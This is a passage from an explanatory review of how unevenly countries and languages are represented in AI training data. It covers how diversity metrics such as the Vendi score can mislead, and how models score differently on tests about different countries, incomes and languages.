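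More images from a country did not reliably bring more variety. Basu and colleagues scored how much each country's images of a subject differed from one another, and the correlation between this score and the number of images averaged 0.54 in Re-LAION2B-en. It was 0.93 for valleys but only 0.25 for apartments. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety. Its captions were mostly about mountains, scenic views and bridges, while Mexico's covered a wider range of themes, including police and migrants. Norway's large allocation would therefore teach a model less about Norwegian life than the number suggests, and Mexico's wider range is not necessarily a fairer picture of the country. (How to score variety is a difficult problem in itself.)

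### Languages in Common Crawl

Common Crawl's own count is the best public record of language shares in text data. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives figures from the July 2026 crawl for English, Turkish, Persian and Arabic, and *M-GATE* gives figures from a 2026 crawl for the other languages below.

| Main language of page | Pages per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| English | 40,578 |
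| Turkish | 1,346 |
| Czech | 1,150 |
| Indonesian | 1,100 |
| Korean | 840 |
| Persian | 704 |
| Arabic | 655 |
| Kyrgyz | 13 |
| Tagalog | 10 |
| Khmer | 9 |

The number of speakers explains little of this. Czech has slightly more pages than Indonesian, though Indonesian has roughly twenty times as many speakers. Turkish has twice as many pages as Arabic, which has several times as many speakers. The detector's undercounting of non-Latin scripts may explain part of the Arabic shortfall, and *M-GATE* also cites Arabic's many dialects as a cause. Because the table counts pages rather than words, it understates the amount of text in languages with long pages.

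*The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* argues that "low-resource" is the wrong description of Persian, because a language with 0.7% of a crawl this size has plenty of raw text but lacks labelled examples for particular tasks. Khmer is short of raw text as well, with about one page for every 4,500 in English.

### Covering a language without covering its countries

Besides raw text, developers use smaller datasets for particular tasks, such as translation or question answering. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) surveys which countries these datasets describe. The researchers began with 119,963 entries in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research papers on language processing. They used language models to find papers that introduced or extended a dataset and to extract the countries it covered. People checked 400 records and found that the models had often inferred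 a country from the authors' affiliations or from the language. The researchers tightened the rules and repeated the extraction, which left 13,462 records. For records that also appeared in a hand-compiled collection, that collection supported 94.7% of the country assignments.

Nwatu and colleagues found that only 18.2% of the records had a documented country. The figure rose to 26.0% when they also accepted indirect evidence, such as a dialect specific to one place. For the other 74%, a reader of the paper cannot tell whose language the dataset contains.

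Among the records with a documented country, the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany accounted for 36.4% of country mentions, and 39 of 197 countries had no dataset. Nwatu and colleagues also paired every country with each of 30 types of task, and 79.2% of the pairs were empty, meaning that no paper in the archive documents such a dataset. The count excludes datasets that exist only on Hugging Face or on a government website, and those whose authors did not name the country. English appears in 70.7% of the records without a country and in 49.9% of those with one, so records that include English are more likely to lack a country.

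In these records, a dataset's language is often a poor guide to the countries it represents. Chinese is a fair guide, since China accounted for 89.2% of the country mentions in Chinese-language datasets. In French-language datasets, France, Switzerland and Canada accounted for about 63%, although many of the world's French speakers live in Africa. In English-language datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and India accounted for about half. A developer could truthfully report that a model was trained on French data even if almost none of it came from Senegal or the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

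Institutions outside a country make many of the datasets about it. Nwatu and colleagues compared the 62 countries for which they had enough records. For 39 of them, most of the datasets involved no institution in the country. Egyptian institutions took part in about 6 of 55 datasets about Egypt, and Nigerian institutions in about 8 of 37 about Nigeria. Chinese institutions took part in 75% of those about China. The count is based on authors' institutions, so a Nigerian researcher at an American university counts as American. A dataset's makers choose the topics and write the instructions for annotators, and makers abroad may not know what a local user would ask, though their datasets aren't necessarily worse.

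### How filters remove text

Developers pass crawled data through a series of automatic filters before training a model on it, and each filter can remove more from one group than from another. C4, an English dataset that Google built from Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl, is a well-documented example.

**Language identification.** A detector estimates the probability that a page is in each language, mostly from short sequences of letters. C4 includes only pages rated at least 99% likely to be English. That threshold excludes most non-English text, but it can also exclude English that mixes in words from another language or uses nonstandard spelling.

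Simple rules then removed menus, error messages and other unwanted text. For example, C4 kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark. Such rules do not transfer well between languages. *DCAD-2000* (2025), a dataset covering more than 2,000 languages, gives the example of average word counts, which vary too much between languages for one threshold to suit them all. Thai has no spaces between words, so a program that splits text at spaces would count a Thai paragraph as a few very long words.

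**Blocklists.** C4's makers also removed every page that contained any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used a statistical model to estimate each page's dialect from its vocabulary. They found that the blocklist had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White American English. Pages that mentioned sexual orientation, with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", were also especially likely to be removed, and many of them were neither offensive nor sexual.

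**Quality classifiers.** A quality filter scores each text, and the developer keeps the texts that score high. To build the filter for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages, so "quality" meant resemblance to those sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues built a copy of this filter and ran it on articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools, and from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas, tended to score higher. The scores did not track how factually reliable news sources were or whether books had won literary prizes. Because the students were all writing the same kind of text, the comparison is fairer than one between blogs and encyclopedias, though their topics still differed.

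*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) extracted people's interests, occupations and locations from 10.3 million "about" pages, on which website owners describe themselves. It then applied ten filters that developers had used for English data. Some quality classifiers acted like topic filters, keeping or dropping sites by subject regardless of how well they were written. Some language detectors failed to recognise English pages from certain parts of the world. A detector can therefore exclude the writing of people whose English differs from its training examples before the quality of that writing is assessed.

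C4 and the GPT-3 filter date from 2019 and 2020, and developers of newer multilingual datasets have changed several of these steps. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a large open collection of web text, developers gave the language detector more examples of four languages, including Dari and Paraguayan Guaraní. They also removed capital letters, digits and symbols before detection, which helped the detector handle the irregular spelling of web pages. FineWeb-2, Hugging Face's collection of web text in languages other than English, uses separately tuned thresholds for more than 1,000 languages. Common Crawl worked with language communities on *CommonLID* (2026), a benchmark of 109 languages, to show which detectors still fail on web text.

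Quality classifiers are still used mainly for large languages. For *Apertus* (2025), an open language model from Switzerland, developers scored FineWeb-2 pages in 20 languages, from Russian to Vietnamese, and kept the best 10% or 33%. They sampled pages at random in every other language. Random sampling spares smaller languages a classifier's biases, but leaves them with a larger proportion of spam and poor machine translation if the original pages contain much of either. Testing whether a given filter helps or harms a group requires training models with and without it.

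### Who is left when publishers opt out

Website owners also keep text out of datasets by telling crawlers not to collect it. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on news outlets that governments own, fund or control. They compiled the outlets' web addresses and searched for them in FineWeb-2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb. They used a published database of state media to distinguish outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC, from those without it, such as Russia's RT.

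State media, whether controlled or independent, make up a tiny part of the English data, 0.19% of pages in 2025. But the controlled outlets' share of those pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues found that this share jumped twice. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. From late 2024, the number from independent outlets fell several-fold because publishers had begun to block crawlers, while the number from controlled outlets changed far less. These figures apply the 2025 ratings to every year, and those ratings had just moved the US government's foreign broadcasters, such as Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the share still rises from 33% to 82%, so the reclassification explains only a little of the increase.

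State media supply a large share of FineWeb-2's pages in some smaller languages: 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen, 7.8% in Belarusian and 6.8% in Khmer, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. These figures include the outlets of every government that publishes in the language, and not all are propaganda. In Māori and Scottish Gaelic, where the shares are also above 6%, all of the state media pages come from independent public broadcasters. In Uyghur, 58.5% of the state media pages come from controlled outlets, or about one in ten of all Uyghur pages. A table of the languages in the dataset would not show how much of the Uyghur text came from governments.

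### From the data to the model

An audit describes what a model could learn from, but the model may behave differently. Basu and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion v1.3, an image generator trained on the English part of LAION, the collection from which Re-LAION derives. They asked it for 250 pictures of each subject in each country. The pictures were fairly realistic, but real photographs of the same subject and country were on average 2.7 times as varied. The generator's Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated, although the real photographs of Indian cars in the dataset showed a wide range, so someone who had audited only those photographs would not have predicted this. The short prompts, such as "photo of a car in India", may explain some of the lost variety, since real captions often contain more detail.

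A model may also do better on a group than the group's small share of the data suggests, because examples from other groups may help, as the scaling law allows. A small share in an audit is therefore a reason to test the model on that group, but it does not measure how badly the model will do.

Researchers usually cannot audit the training data of the most widely used models, because the developers have not released it. This is true of image generators such as DALL·E and Imagen and of the leading language models. Researchers study open datasets instead, on the reasonable assumption that closed ones draw on much of the same web. But the proportions may differ a great deal, since a developer can buy text, commission more of it, or repeat some languages and cut others. Even when a dataset is open, its proportions are not the ones used in training. Six languages supply 60% of FineWeb-2's documents,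 for example, and the Apertus developers cut all six to a third or a tenth.

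## Why diversity is hard to measure

Suppose an audit finds that a dataset has 700 photographs from one country and 100 from each of three others. Whether the dataset is diverse depends on what else varies in the photographs, whether photographs are the right thing to count, and what mix of countries the developer wanted. Two careful auditors can judge these questions differently and disagree about whether the same dataset is diverse.

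### Attributes, units and targets

To measure a dataset's diversity, an auditor first has to choose which attribute to measure. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets described as diverse by their makers. By "diverse", the makers meant variety in anything from weather, clothing and ethnicity to verbs and annotators' personalities. Even makers who chose the same attribute divided it into different categories. Of four datasets said to show diverse weather, one had nine weather categories and another had three.

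Which attributes to measure depends on the task. For *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (Sourget, Claßen and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked a radiology resident what makes a collection of chest X-rays diverse. The resident mainly named the scanner, because manufacturers process images differently, and did not at first mention patients' sex or age. An audit that counted only men and women would have missed the attribute this resident considered most important.

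Measured diversity also depends on the unit counted. If one country supplies 1,000 web pages of 200 words each and another supplies 100 pages of 5,000 words, the first country has 91% of the pages but only 29% of the words. Counting writers can give a third answer, since one person may have written hundreds of the pages. In Sourget and colleagues' study of chest X-rays, the training images were split almost evenly between two scanners, which supplied 43,047 and 43,413. But of the 306 training images that showed a collapsed lung, the condition the model was meant to detect, 270 came from one scanner and 36 from the other.

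Measuring diversity also requires choosing the population that the dataset should resemble. English's share of Common Crawl is about nine times the share of people who grew up speaking it, but slightly below its share of websites by W3Techs' count. English is therefore heavily overrepresented if the data should represent the world's people, but about right if it should represent the web.

An auditor also has to decide how large a mismatch must be before it counts. Basu and colleagues set the limit for underrepresentation at two-thirds of a country's real share. Earlier work on language models, which they cite, looked only for extreme cases and set it at one-third. The one-third limit would shorten the list of underrepresented countries without any change in the data.

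### Three families of measure

Suppose four countries have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the target population. Dataset A is the one described above, with 70, 10, 10 and 10% of its images from them. Dataset B has 25% from each.

One family of measures gives the distance from a target. The simplest is total variation:

distance = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ is country *i*'s share of the dataset and *t*ᵢ is its share of the target. The result is the fraction of images that the developer would have to replace with images from other countries to match the target exactly. For A it is ½(0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.30, and for B it is ½(0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.20, so B is closer. With a different target, the answer can change completely:

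| Target | Target shares (%) | Distance of A | Distance of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the four countries | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Internet users, if most live in the largest country | 65 / 15 / 10 / 10 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Users of a service available only in the two smallest countries | 0 / 0 / 50 / 50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Dataset A is an almost perfect miniature of the internet users and a very poor one of the service's users.

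Another family needs no target. Ecologists describe a forest by its effective number of species, and the same formula gives a dataset's effective number of groups:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which is highest when all the shares are equal. The effective number is the number of equally common groups that would have the same entropy. It is 4.0 for B and about 2.6 for A, because A's three small shares add little. But the target population has an effective number of only 3.6, so by this measure B is more diverse than the population it should represent. The measure also ignores which country has which share. A dataset with 70% of its images from the smallest country and 10% from each of the others would have the same effective number as A, though its distance from the target would be 0.60.

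Neither formula depends on what the images show. A third family of metrics measures how much the items differ from one another. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) introduced the best-known of these, which is calculated in four steps.

1. Choose a function that scores the similarity of two items, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. Usually a neural network first turns each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the function compares the lists.
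2. Put the similarity of every pair of the *n* items in an *n* × *n* table, and divide every entry by *n*.
3. Find the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These add up to 1 and describe how the variation is spread over independent directions.
4. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

This applies the effective-number formula to eigenvalues instead of shares, giving the effective number of distinct items. For two images with similarity *s*, the eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. Two unrelated images score 2, two identical ones score 1, and two with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.2.

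Friedman and Dieng also prove a rule for combining groups. If images from different countries have nothing in common, the whole dataset's score is the effective number of countries multiplied by the geometric mean of the countries' own Vendi scores, weighted by share. Suppose B's images are near-duplicates within each country, so that each country scores only 1.2, while A's are varied and each country scores 10. Then B scores 4.0 × 1.2 = 4.8 and A scores 2.6 × 10 = 26, which reverses their order. A scores higher than B if its countries each score above about 1.9.

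### How the scores can mislead

Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, looked for cases where a diversity score contradicts common sense. One of the most popular measures is the average distance between pairs of items. For 16 points in a square with sides of length 1, this average is highest, at 0.91, when four points share each corner. Points spread over the whole square average 0.71, although they occupy 16 places instead of four.

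Mironov and Prokhorenkova proposed three rules for a good measure. It should rise whenever items move further apart, a duplicate should always count for less than a new item, and tiny changes in the data should never make the score jump. None of the existing measures they examined satisfies all three. The Vendi score breaks the first rule. In an example with three points on a circle, moving one point further from the other two lowered the score from 1.941 to 1.916. Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed two measures that satisfy all three rules, but both take far too long to compute on real datasets.

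The Vendi score also depends heavily on the similarity function. Sourget and colleagues scored sets of handwritten digits whose strokes they had thinned or thickened. When they compared raw pixels, the thin digits scored 38 and the thick ones 14. When they compared the directions of edges, the thick digits scored slightly higher, at 10.2 against 9.7. *GeoDiv* (2026), which presents a framework for judging how varied generated images of countries are, compared Vendi scores with more specific ratings. The scores correlated moderately with variety in the main object's appearance but only weakly with variety in the background, apparent wealth and state of repair, so a set of kitchen images from only rich homes might still score well.

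Diversity scores can also depend on sample size. In *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026), the Vendi score of real photographs kept rising as the researchers drew larger samples from the same collection. A country with 100,000 images may therefore score higher than one with 100 simply because it has more images. If Basu and colleagues used samples of different sizes, this could explain some of the correlation they found between a country's number of images and their variety. The Vendi score also comes in several versions. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, describe some that are more sensitive to rare items and others that are more sensitive to duplicates.

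Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic test of diversity measures so far in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*. They separated diversity into three components: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are from each other). For each component, they built series of five datasets in which only that component changed, then checked whether 21 measures ranked the datasets correctly. They used both simulated data and sentences from English Wikipedia.

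No measure responded to only one component of diversity. A higher score could mean that the data gained new groups or a more even mix of the old ones, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. On the Wikipedia sentences, the best measure had an average correlation of 0.88 with the true order, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. Average distance, a popular measure, did about half as well on real text as on simulated data. Some results also changed when the researchers switched embedding models.

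### Missing labels, coarse categories and empty cells

Datasets often don't record the attribute that researchers want to measure. More than half of the captions that Basu and colleagues studied name no place, and most of the language datasets in the *AtlasNLP* survey have no documented country. The X-ray collection records each scanner's manufacturer but not the software that processed the image. The radiology resident considered this software important, and it can differ between machines of the same make.

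Other attributes are sensitive. People may not want a dataset to record their ethnicity, religion or sexuality, and such a record could harm them if it leaked. Dataset makers sometimes record a substitute. Zhao and colleagues describe one team that considered ethnicity labels too subjective and had annotators record apparent skin tone instead, on a medical scale whose reliability is in doubt. This avoids asking people about their ancestry, but skin tone is a different attribute from ethnicity.

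Diversity is even harder for outsiders to measure when the training data is secret. *Evaluation of Geographical Distortions in Language Models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) estimated coverage indirectly from tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for a model. A tokenizer usually keeps common words whole and breaks up rare ones, so how it splits a place name suggests how often that name appeared in the text used to build the tokenizer. How often people mention a place is different from how much its residents write.

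Categories can also be too coarse. A country label does not distinguish a Lagos office from a village in northern Nigeria, and Norway's many images were less varied than Mexico's. In the four-country example, suppose A's large country has seven regions, each with 10% of the images, while all of B's images come from capital cities. Counting by region raises A's effective number from 2.6 to 10, while B's stays at 4. But finer categories are not always available. Su and colleagues note that dialects blend into one another, so any count of dialects depends on where someone draws the lines.

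A dataset can be balanced on each attribute separately and still leave out whole groups. It could be half women and half rural, for example, but include no rural women. Checking every combination would reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 195 countries, two sexes, six age bands, five income levels and an urban–rural split, there are 23,400. A million images would average only about 43 per combination, and web images are far from evenly spread. Even two attributes can leave too few examples when one is rare. Sourget and colleagues held back more than 21,000 X-rays for testing, but only three showed a collapsed lung and came from the scanner that was less common among such cases. Any estimate of how well a model detects the condition on that scanner depends on those three images.

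### Diversity as a claim to be tested

Zhao and colleagues argue that dataset makers should treat diversity the way psychologists treat intelligence, as an abstract quality that nobody can observe directly. They recommend that makers define what they mean by diversity, choose observable indicators of it, and then check that the indicators are reliable and valid. An indicator is reliable if repeating the collection gives a similar result, and valid if it captures what the definition describes.

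Few of the 135 datasets came close to this standard. Only 52.9% of the papers explained why diverse data was needed, and 56.3% gave details of quality control. About three-quarters did not discuss the limitations of their collection method. Of 21 datasets that people had gathered in the real world, 13 lacked information on who gathered the data, where and when. The review covers papers published up to September 2022, so practice may have improved since then.

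People often wrongly assume that a large dataset must be diverse. One collection of crowd photographs, for example, was said to have more varied backgrounds and scenes because of its size. Another mistake is to treat a model's performance as proof that its dataset is diverse, as 48.5% of the papers did. The model may score well because it has learned a shortcut. In an early set of questions about pictures, a model could do well on those beginning "Do you see a" by always answering yes.

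Zhao and colleagues suggest more direct checks, such as training a model on the new dataset and testing it on an existing one said to have the same kind of diversity, then doing the reverse. If each model does about as well on the other dataset as on its own, the two datasets probably contain a similar range of material. They also apply their advice to Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million photographs whose makers claim geographic diversity. They praise its clearly defined indicators, which include each photograph's country and that country's income level. But software inferred the country from captions, where "Georgia" could mean a country or a US state. The makers also did not publish their instructions to photographers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the variety of objects came from careful planning or from the number of pictures.

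This advice has drawbacks. Documentation takes time, and research conferences seldom reward it, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Some standard checks can also work against diversity. For example, agreement between annotators is a common sign of reliability, but a dataset meant to collect a range of opinions has failed if everyone agrees.

### Do the scores predict performance?

Even a flawed diversity score could be useful to developers if higher-scoring datasets produced better models. Several teams have tested this since 2025, with conflicting results.

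In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned more than 300 language models on sets of mathematics or logic problems of similar quality, and compared sets of the same size. They computed each set's Vendi score from gradients, which describe how training on an example would change a model's parameters. This version, G-Vendi, had a correlation of about 0.9 with performance on unfamiliar tests, compared with 0.75 in mathematics and 0.84 in logic for the ordinary version, which is computed from embeddings.

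Another experiment shows why the two versions differ. The researchers generated two sets of 10,000 problems, one from 10,000 examples and only 100 imaginary personas, and the other from 100 examples and 10,000 personas. Models trained on the first set scored 55, and those trained on the second scored 38. G-Vendi correctly ranked the first set higher, while the embedding version ranked the second higher. Varying the people mentioned in the problems did little to teach mathematics, though it might matter a great deal for another task.

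Bilmes, Bhatt and Das (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about the gradient version in *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?*. They trained image classifiers on many subsets of ImageNet, each with 10% of the images. Accuracy rose with the Vendi score up to a point, but fell among subsets chosen to have the highest scores. Bilmes and colleagues think Jung and colleagues missed this because the datasets Jung's team used did not span the full range of scores. A score that works for comparing ordinary datasets can therefore fail when a developer selects data to maximise it.

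In the same experiments, a measure called facility location predicted accuracy well. It is high when every image in the full collection has a close match in the subset. But ImageNet's test photographs come from the same heavily American sources as its training photographs, so a subset that covers ImageNet well may not cover the world.

Facility location did not track performance for every model. In *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on 53 sets of 10,000 instructions and a Qwen model on 25 such sets. Facility location's correlation with performance was 0.77 for Llama and 0.08 for Qwen, while the Vendi score's was 0.78 for Llama and 0.60 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues' own measure, NovelSum, had the highest correlations, at 0.97 and 0.90, but they designed it after studying where the other measures had failed on the Llama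 sets, so the 0.97 is not an independent test.

Sourget and colleagues trained models on five versions of the X-ray collection: all the images, each sex alone, and each of two scanners alone. Vendi scores correlated poorly with performance. One Vendi score was higher for the images from a single scanner than for the whole collection, although the model trained on that scanner's images did much worse. A measure of distance from the test images did better, and correctly ranked the two single-scanner sets last. But five training sets are very few, and the one that did worst had only 36 images of collapsed lungs, which could explain its result regardless of diversity.

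*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) also found that a distance worked better than a simple count. Researchers trained small language models on 63 mixes of 100,000 words each, using data from different numbers of children. The number of children explained 67% of the differences in how well the models predicted new text, while a distance based on word frequencies explained 93%. Adding children had no clear effect on a grammar test, so whether diversity appears to help can depend on which outcome is measured. In *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), French language models had a higher training loss on text selected for diversity than on random text, perhaps only because varied text is harder to predict.

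None of these experiments tested whether a diversity score predicts a model's accuracy for people in different countries. They give a developer little reason to choose between two reasonable datasets based on a single score.

### Gross gaps are still visible

Large gaps are much easier to establish. Africa has about 18% of the world's people but only 3.8% of the images that Basu and colleagues could match to a country. For Africa's share of all the images to reach 18%, about 30% of the images without a location would have to be African, nearly eight times its share of the matched images. Differences in how people write captions are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

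Counting words instead of pages, or internet users instead of speakers, would change the gap between English and Khmer in Common Crawl but could not plausibly close it. When gaps are this large, a table of counts by country or language is more useful than a Vendi score, because readers can see which groups are missing and compare the shares with their own target.

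## Tests of finished models across countries, incomes and languages

Anyone with access to a model can test it, even if its developer keeps the training data secret. Researchers give the model comparable tasks from different places, incomes or languages and report a score for each group instead of one average. Making the tasks comparable is difficult. If the questions about one country are harder or the marking is stricter, the model will score lower for that country, regardless of how much of its training data came from there.

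### Photographs of household objects

Anna Rosling Rönnlund of Gapminder, a Swedish educational foundation, created Dollar Street, a website that shows everyday objects in homes around the world. According to *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022), the site featured 430 families in 66 countries, with more than 44,000 photographs. Photographers asked each family about its income, its spending on food and any food it grew, and the team used the answers to estimate monthly consumption. The estimates run from about $27 to $19,671 a month, adjusted for local prices, according to *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025). Researchers can therefore compare how accurately a model recognizes stoves or toothbrushes in poor and rich homes.

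In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and colleagues tested six object-recognition systems on photographs from homes with different incomes. All six were more accurate on photographs from richer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500 a month.

The same kind of object may look different in poor and rich homes, and the photographs can differ in other ways too. For *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), annotators compared 14,000 Dollar Street photographs with typical pictures of the same kind of object. They noted differences in pose, size and style, and whether something hid part of the object. Labels can also cause errors. *Culture Affordance Atlas* gives the example of a straw mat that Dollar Street labels "bed" because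 someone sleeps on it. A model that called it a mat would be marked wrong despite describing the picture correctly.

A second collection, GeoDE, has 61,000 photographs of 40 kinds of object, contributed by people in six world regions. *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 98 image models on GeoDE and on a research version of Dollar Street with 38,000 photographs. The models ranged from early networks to CLIP models trained on two billion captioned images.

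Richards and colleagues tested whether progress on ImageNet carried over to photographs from around the world. They plotted models' accuracy on each test against their accuracy on ImageNet and measured the slope of the line. For every percentage point models gained on ImageNet, they gained an average of 1.44 points on three standard tests of unusual images, such as sketches, but only 0.53 points on Dollar Street. They call this difference in slopes the progress gap, and estimate that progress on standard tests was up to 2.5 times as fast as on the global photographs.

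They also measured each model's geographic disparity, the gap in accuracy between Europe, its best region, and Africa, its worst. On Dollar Street, the gap rose from 5.4 percentage points for the weakest models to 19.1 for the strongest. Accuracy improved in both regions, but almost twice as fast in Europe.

The tripling depends heavily on the starting point. A model that recognises almost nothing anywhere cannot have a large disparity, and the weakest models were probably close to that. ResNets, an older family of networks, already had an average disparity of 14.5 points, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. Much of the increase therefore occurred between the weakest models and ResNets. On GeoDE the disparities were far smaller, at 5.0 points for ResNets and 6.5 for the best CLIP model, and better scores on standard tests did not predict smaller ones.

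So the tripling holds only for Dollar Street. This may be because its African homes are probably much poorer than its European ones, so its regional disparity combines the effects of place and poverty. Labels may also matter. When Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of one model on Dollar Street photographs, its disparity fell from 17.1 points to 5.5 and its accuracy rose from 23% to 77%. The rest of the network could evidently already tell most of the objects apart, though the retraining may also have taught the model Dollar Street's labelling conventions.

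Larger models and larger training sets did not reliably reduce the disparity. DINOv2, a mid-sized model, had the smallest disparity on GeoDE, at 2.5 points. Richards and colleagues attribute this to the careful selection of its training images. All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how large the gap is in current vision models.

### Facts about countries

The simplest matched test for language models asks the same question about different countries. *WorldBench* (Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi, 2024) asked 20 models for 11 national statistics and compared the answers with World Bank data. In a workshop paper on the same test, Moayeri and Feizi (2024) reported that error rates were 1.5 times as high for countries in Sub-Saharan Africa as for those in North America. Every model and every statistic showed disparities of this kind. The models included GPT-4,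 Gemini, Llama 2 and Vicuna, all now several generations old. Published figures for poorer countries may also disagree more often, in which case a model could recall a published figure and still be scored as having a large error.

Tests of other kinds of fact have found similar gaps. *TiEBe* (2025) contains more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and every model tested recalled events in some regions much better than in others. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that every model tested was better at checking statements from the Global North than statements from the Global South.

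A more recent test, *ListQA* (2026), uses questions from Wikipedia whose answers are lists. The overall score mostly reflects North America, which 78% of the questions concern. Models of every family and size did worst on African and Asian content. They did at least as well on South American content as on North American and European content, even though South America is scarce in most of the datasets that researchers have audited. The amount of data may not be the only cause of these differences, or the South American questions may be easier, since each continent's questions come from different Wikipedia pages.

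*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews research that gives good reasons to expect models to recall rare facts poorly. During training, the expected adjustment to a model's parameters from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears. A rare fact therefore has little effect on the parameters, and adjustments from more common material can overwrite that effect. When a model lacks the fact, it tends to produce something common and plausible instead.

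Badhe and colleagues also describe causes that arise after pretraining. Fine-tuning can teach a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. The program that picks each next word often discards the least likely candidates, which may include the correct name. Either could lower a country's score even if its share of the pretraining data stayed the same, so a low score alone does not show the cause.

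### Everyday life in 16 places

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests models on everyday knowledge, much of which is missing from encyclopedias, with questions such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack.

1. Native speakers from 16 countries and regions wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work.
2. The researchers turned these into 500 templates, inserted the name of each place, and had native speakers translate them into the local languages.
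3. Five people from each place answered every question.
4. A model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs.

Sixteen models averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English, 69% on Spain in Spanish, 51% on Iran in Persian, 21% on northern Nigeria in Hausa and 12% on Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4 was the best model overall, but its highest and lowest scores were 57 points apart. Models from outside the West did better on their own regions. Qwen1.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored highest on China, and HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, scored higher than GPT-4 on North Korea.

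The wrong answers also differed in kind. People who reviewed a sample of GPT-4's errors judged 48% of those about Ethiopia to be stereotypes. The model often answered questions about food in West Java with "seblak", a well-known local dish, whatever the question was. It made up a famous Azerbaijani basketball player. Some of its answers about North Korea used words that only South Koreans use, which suggests it was drawing on the better-documented country with the same language.

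### Separating language from place

The 79% and the 12% come from questions in different languages, so the gap reflects both poor knowledge of Ethiopia and poor Amharic. To separate the two, researchers can ask about Ethiopia in English. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) did this for a competition based on an extended version of BLEnD, described in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*. They tested two models themselves: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (April 2025) and Alibaba's Qwen3.

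| Questions about | GPT-4.1, local language | GPT-4.1, English | Qwen3, local language | Qwen3, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | – | 80.2% | – | 78.4% |
| China | 74.2% | 68.8% | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Greece | 69.4% | 64.2% | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| Azerbaijan | 68.4% | 61.8% | 57.2% | 56.8% |
| Algeria | 58.6% | 61.2% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| Assam, India | 47.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% | 49.6% |
| Ethiopia | 35.4% | 42.2% | 24.6% | 40.6% |

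GPT-4.1 scored 45 points lower on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic than on questions about the United States. Switching to English recovered only 7 of those points, so the language accounts for only a small part of the gap. Qwen3 scored almost as high as GPT-4.1 on Ethiopia when the questions were in English, but it scored 16 points lower in Amharic than in English. A developer who wanted to improve Qwen3 for Ethiopians would need to improve its Amharic as well as its coverage of Ethiopia.

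Both models did better when asked in Chinese, Greek or Azerbaijani than in English, perhaps because people mostly discuss local customs in the local language. Myung and colleagues had also found that models did better in the local language when it was widely used, but the 16 models in their earlier test answered questions about Azerbaijan better in English. GPT-4.1 scored 7 points higher in Azerbaijani than in English, which suggests that its Azerbaijani is better than the earlier models' and good enough to express local knowledge.

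For the competition, researchers also collected new answers in 17 more language and country pairs, which allow closer comparisons. On questions about Ireland, GPT-4.1 scored 60% in English and 41% in Irish, a difference due to language alone. Its scores also varied widely between countries within the same language. In Tamil, it scored 65% on Singapore and 39% on Sri Lanka, and in English, it scored 85% on Singapore and 43% on Morocco.

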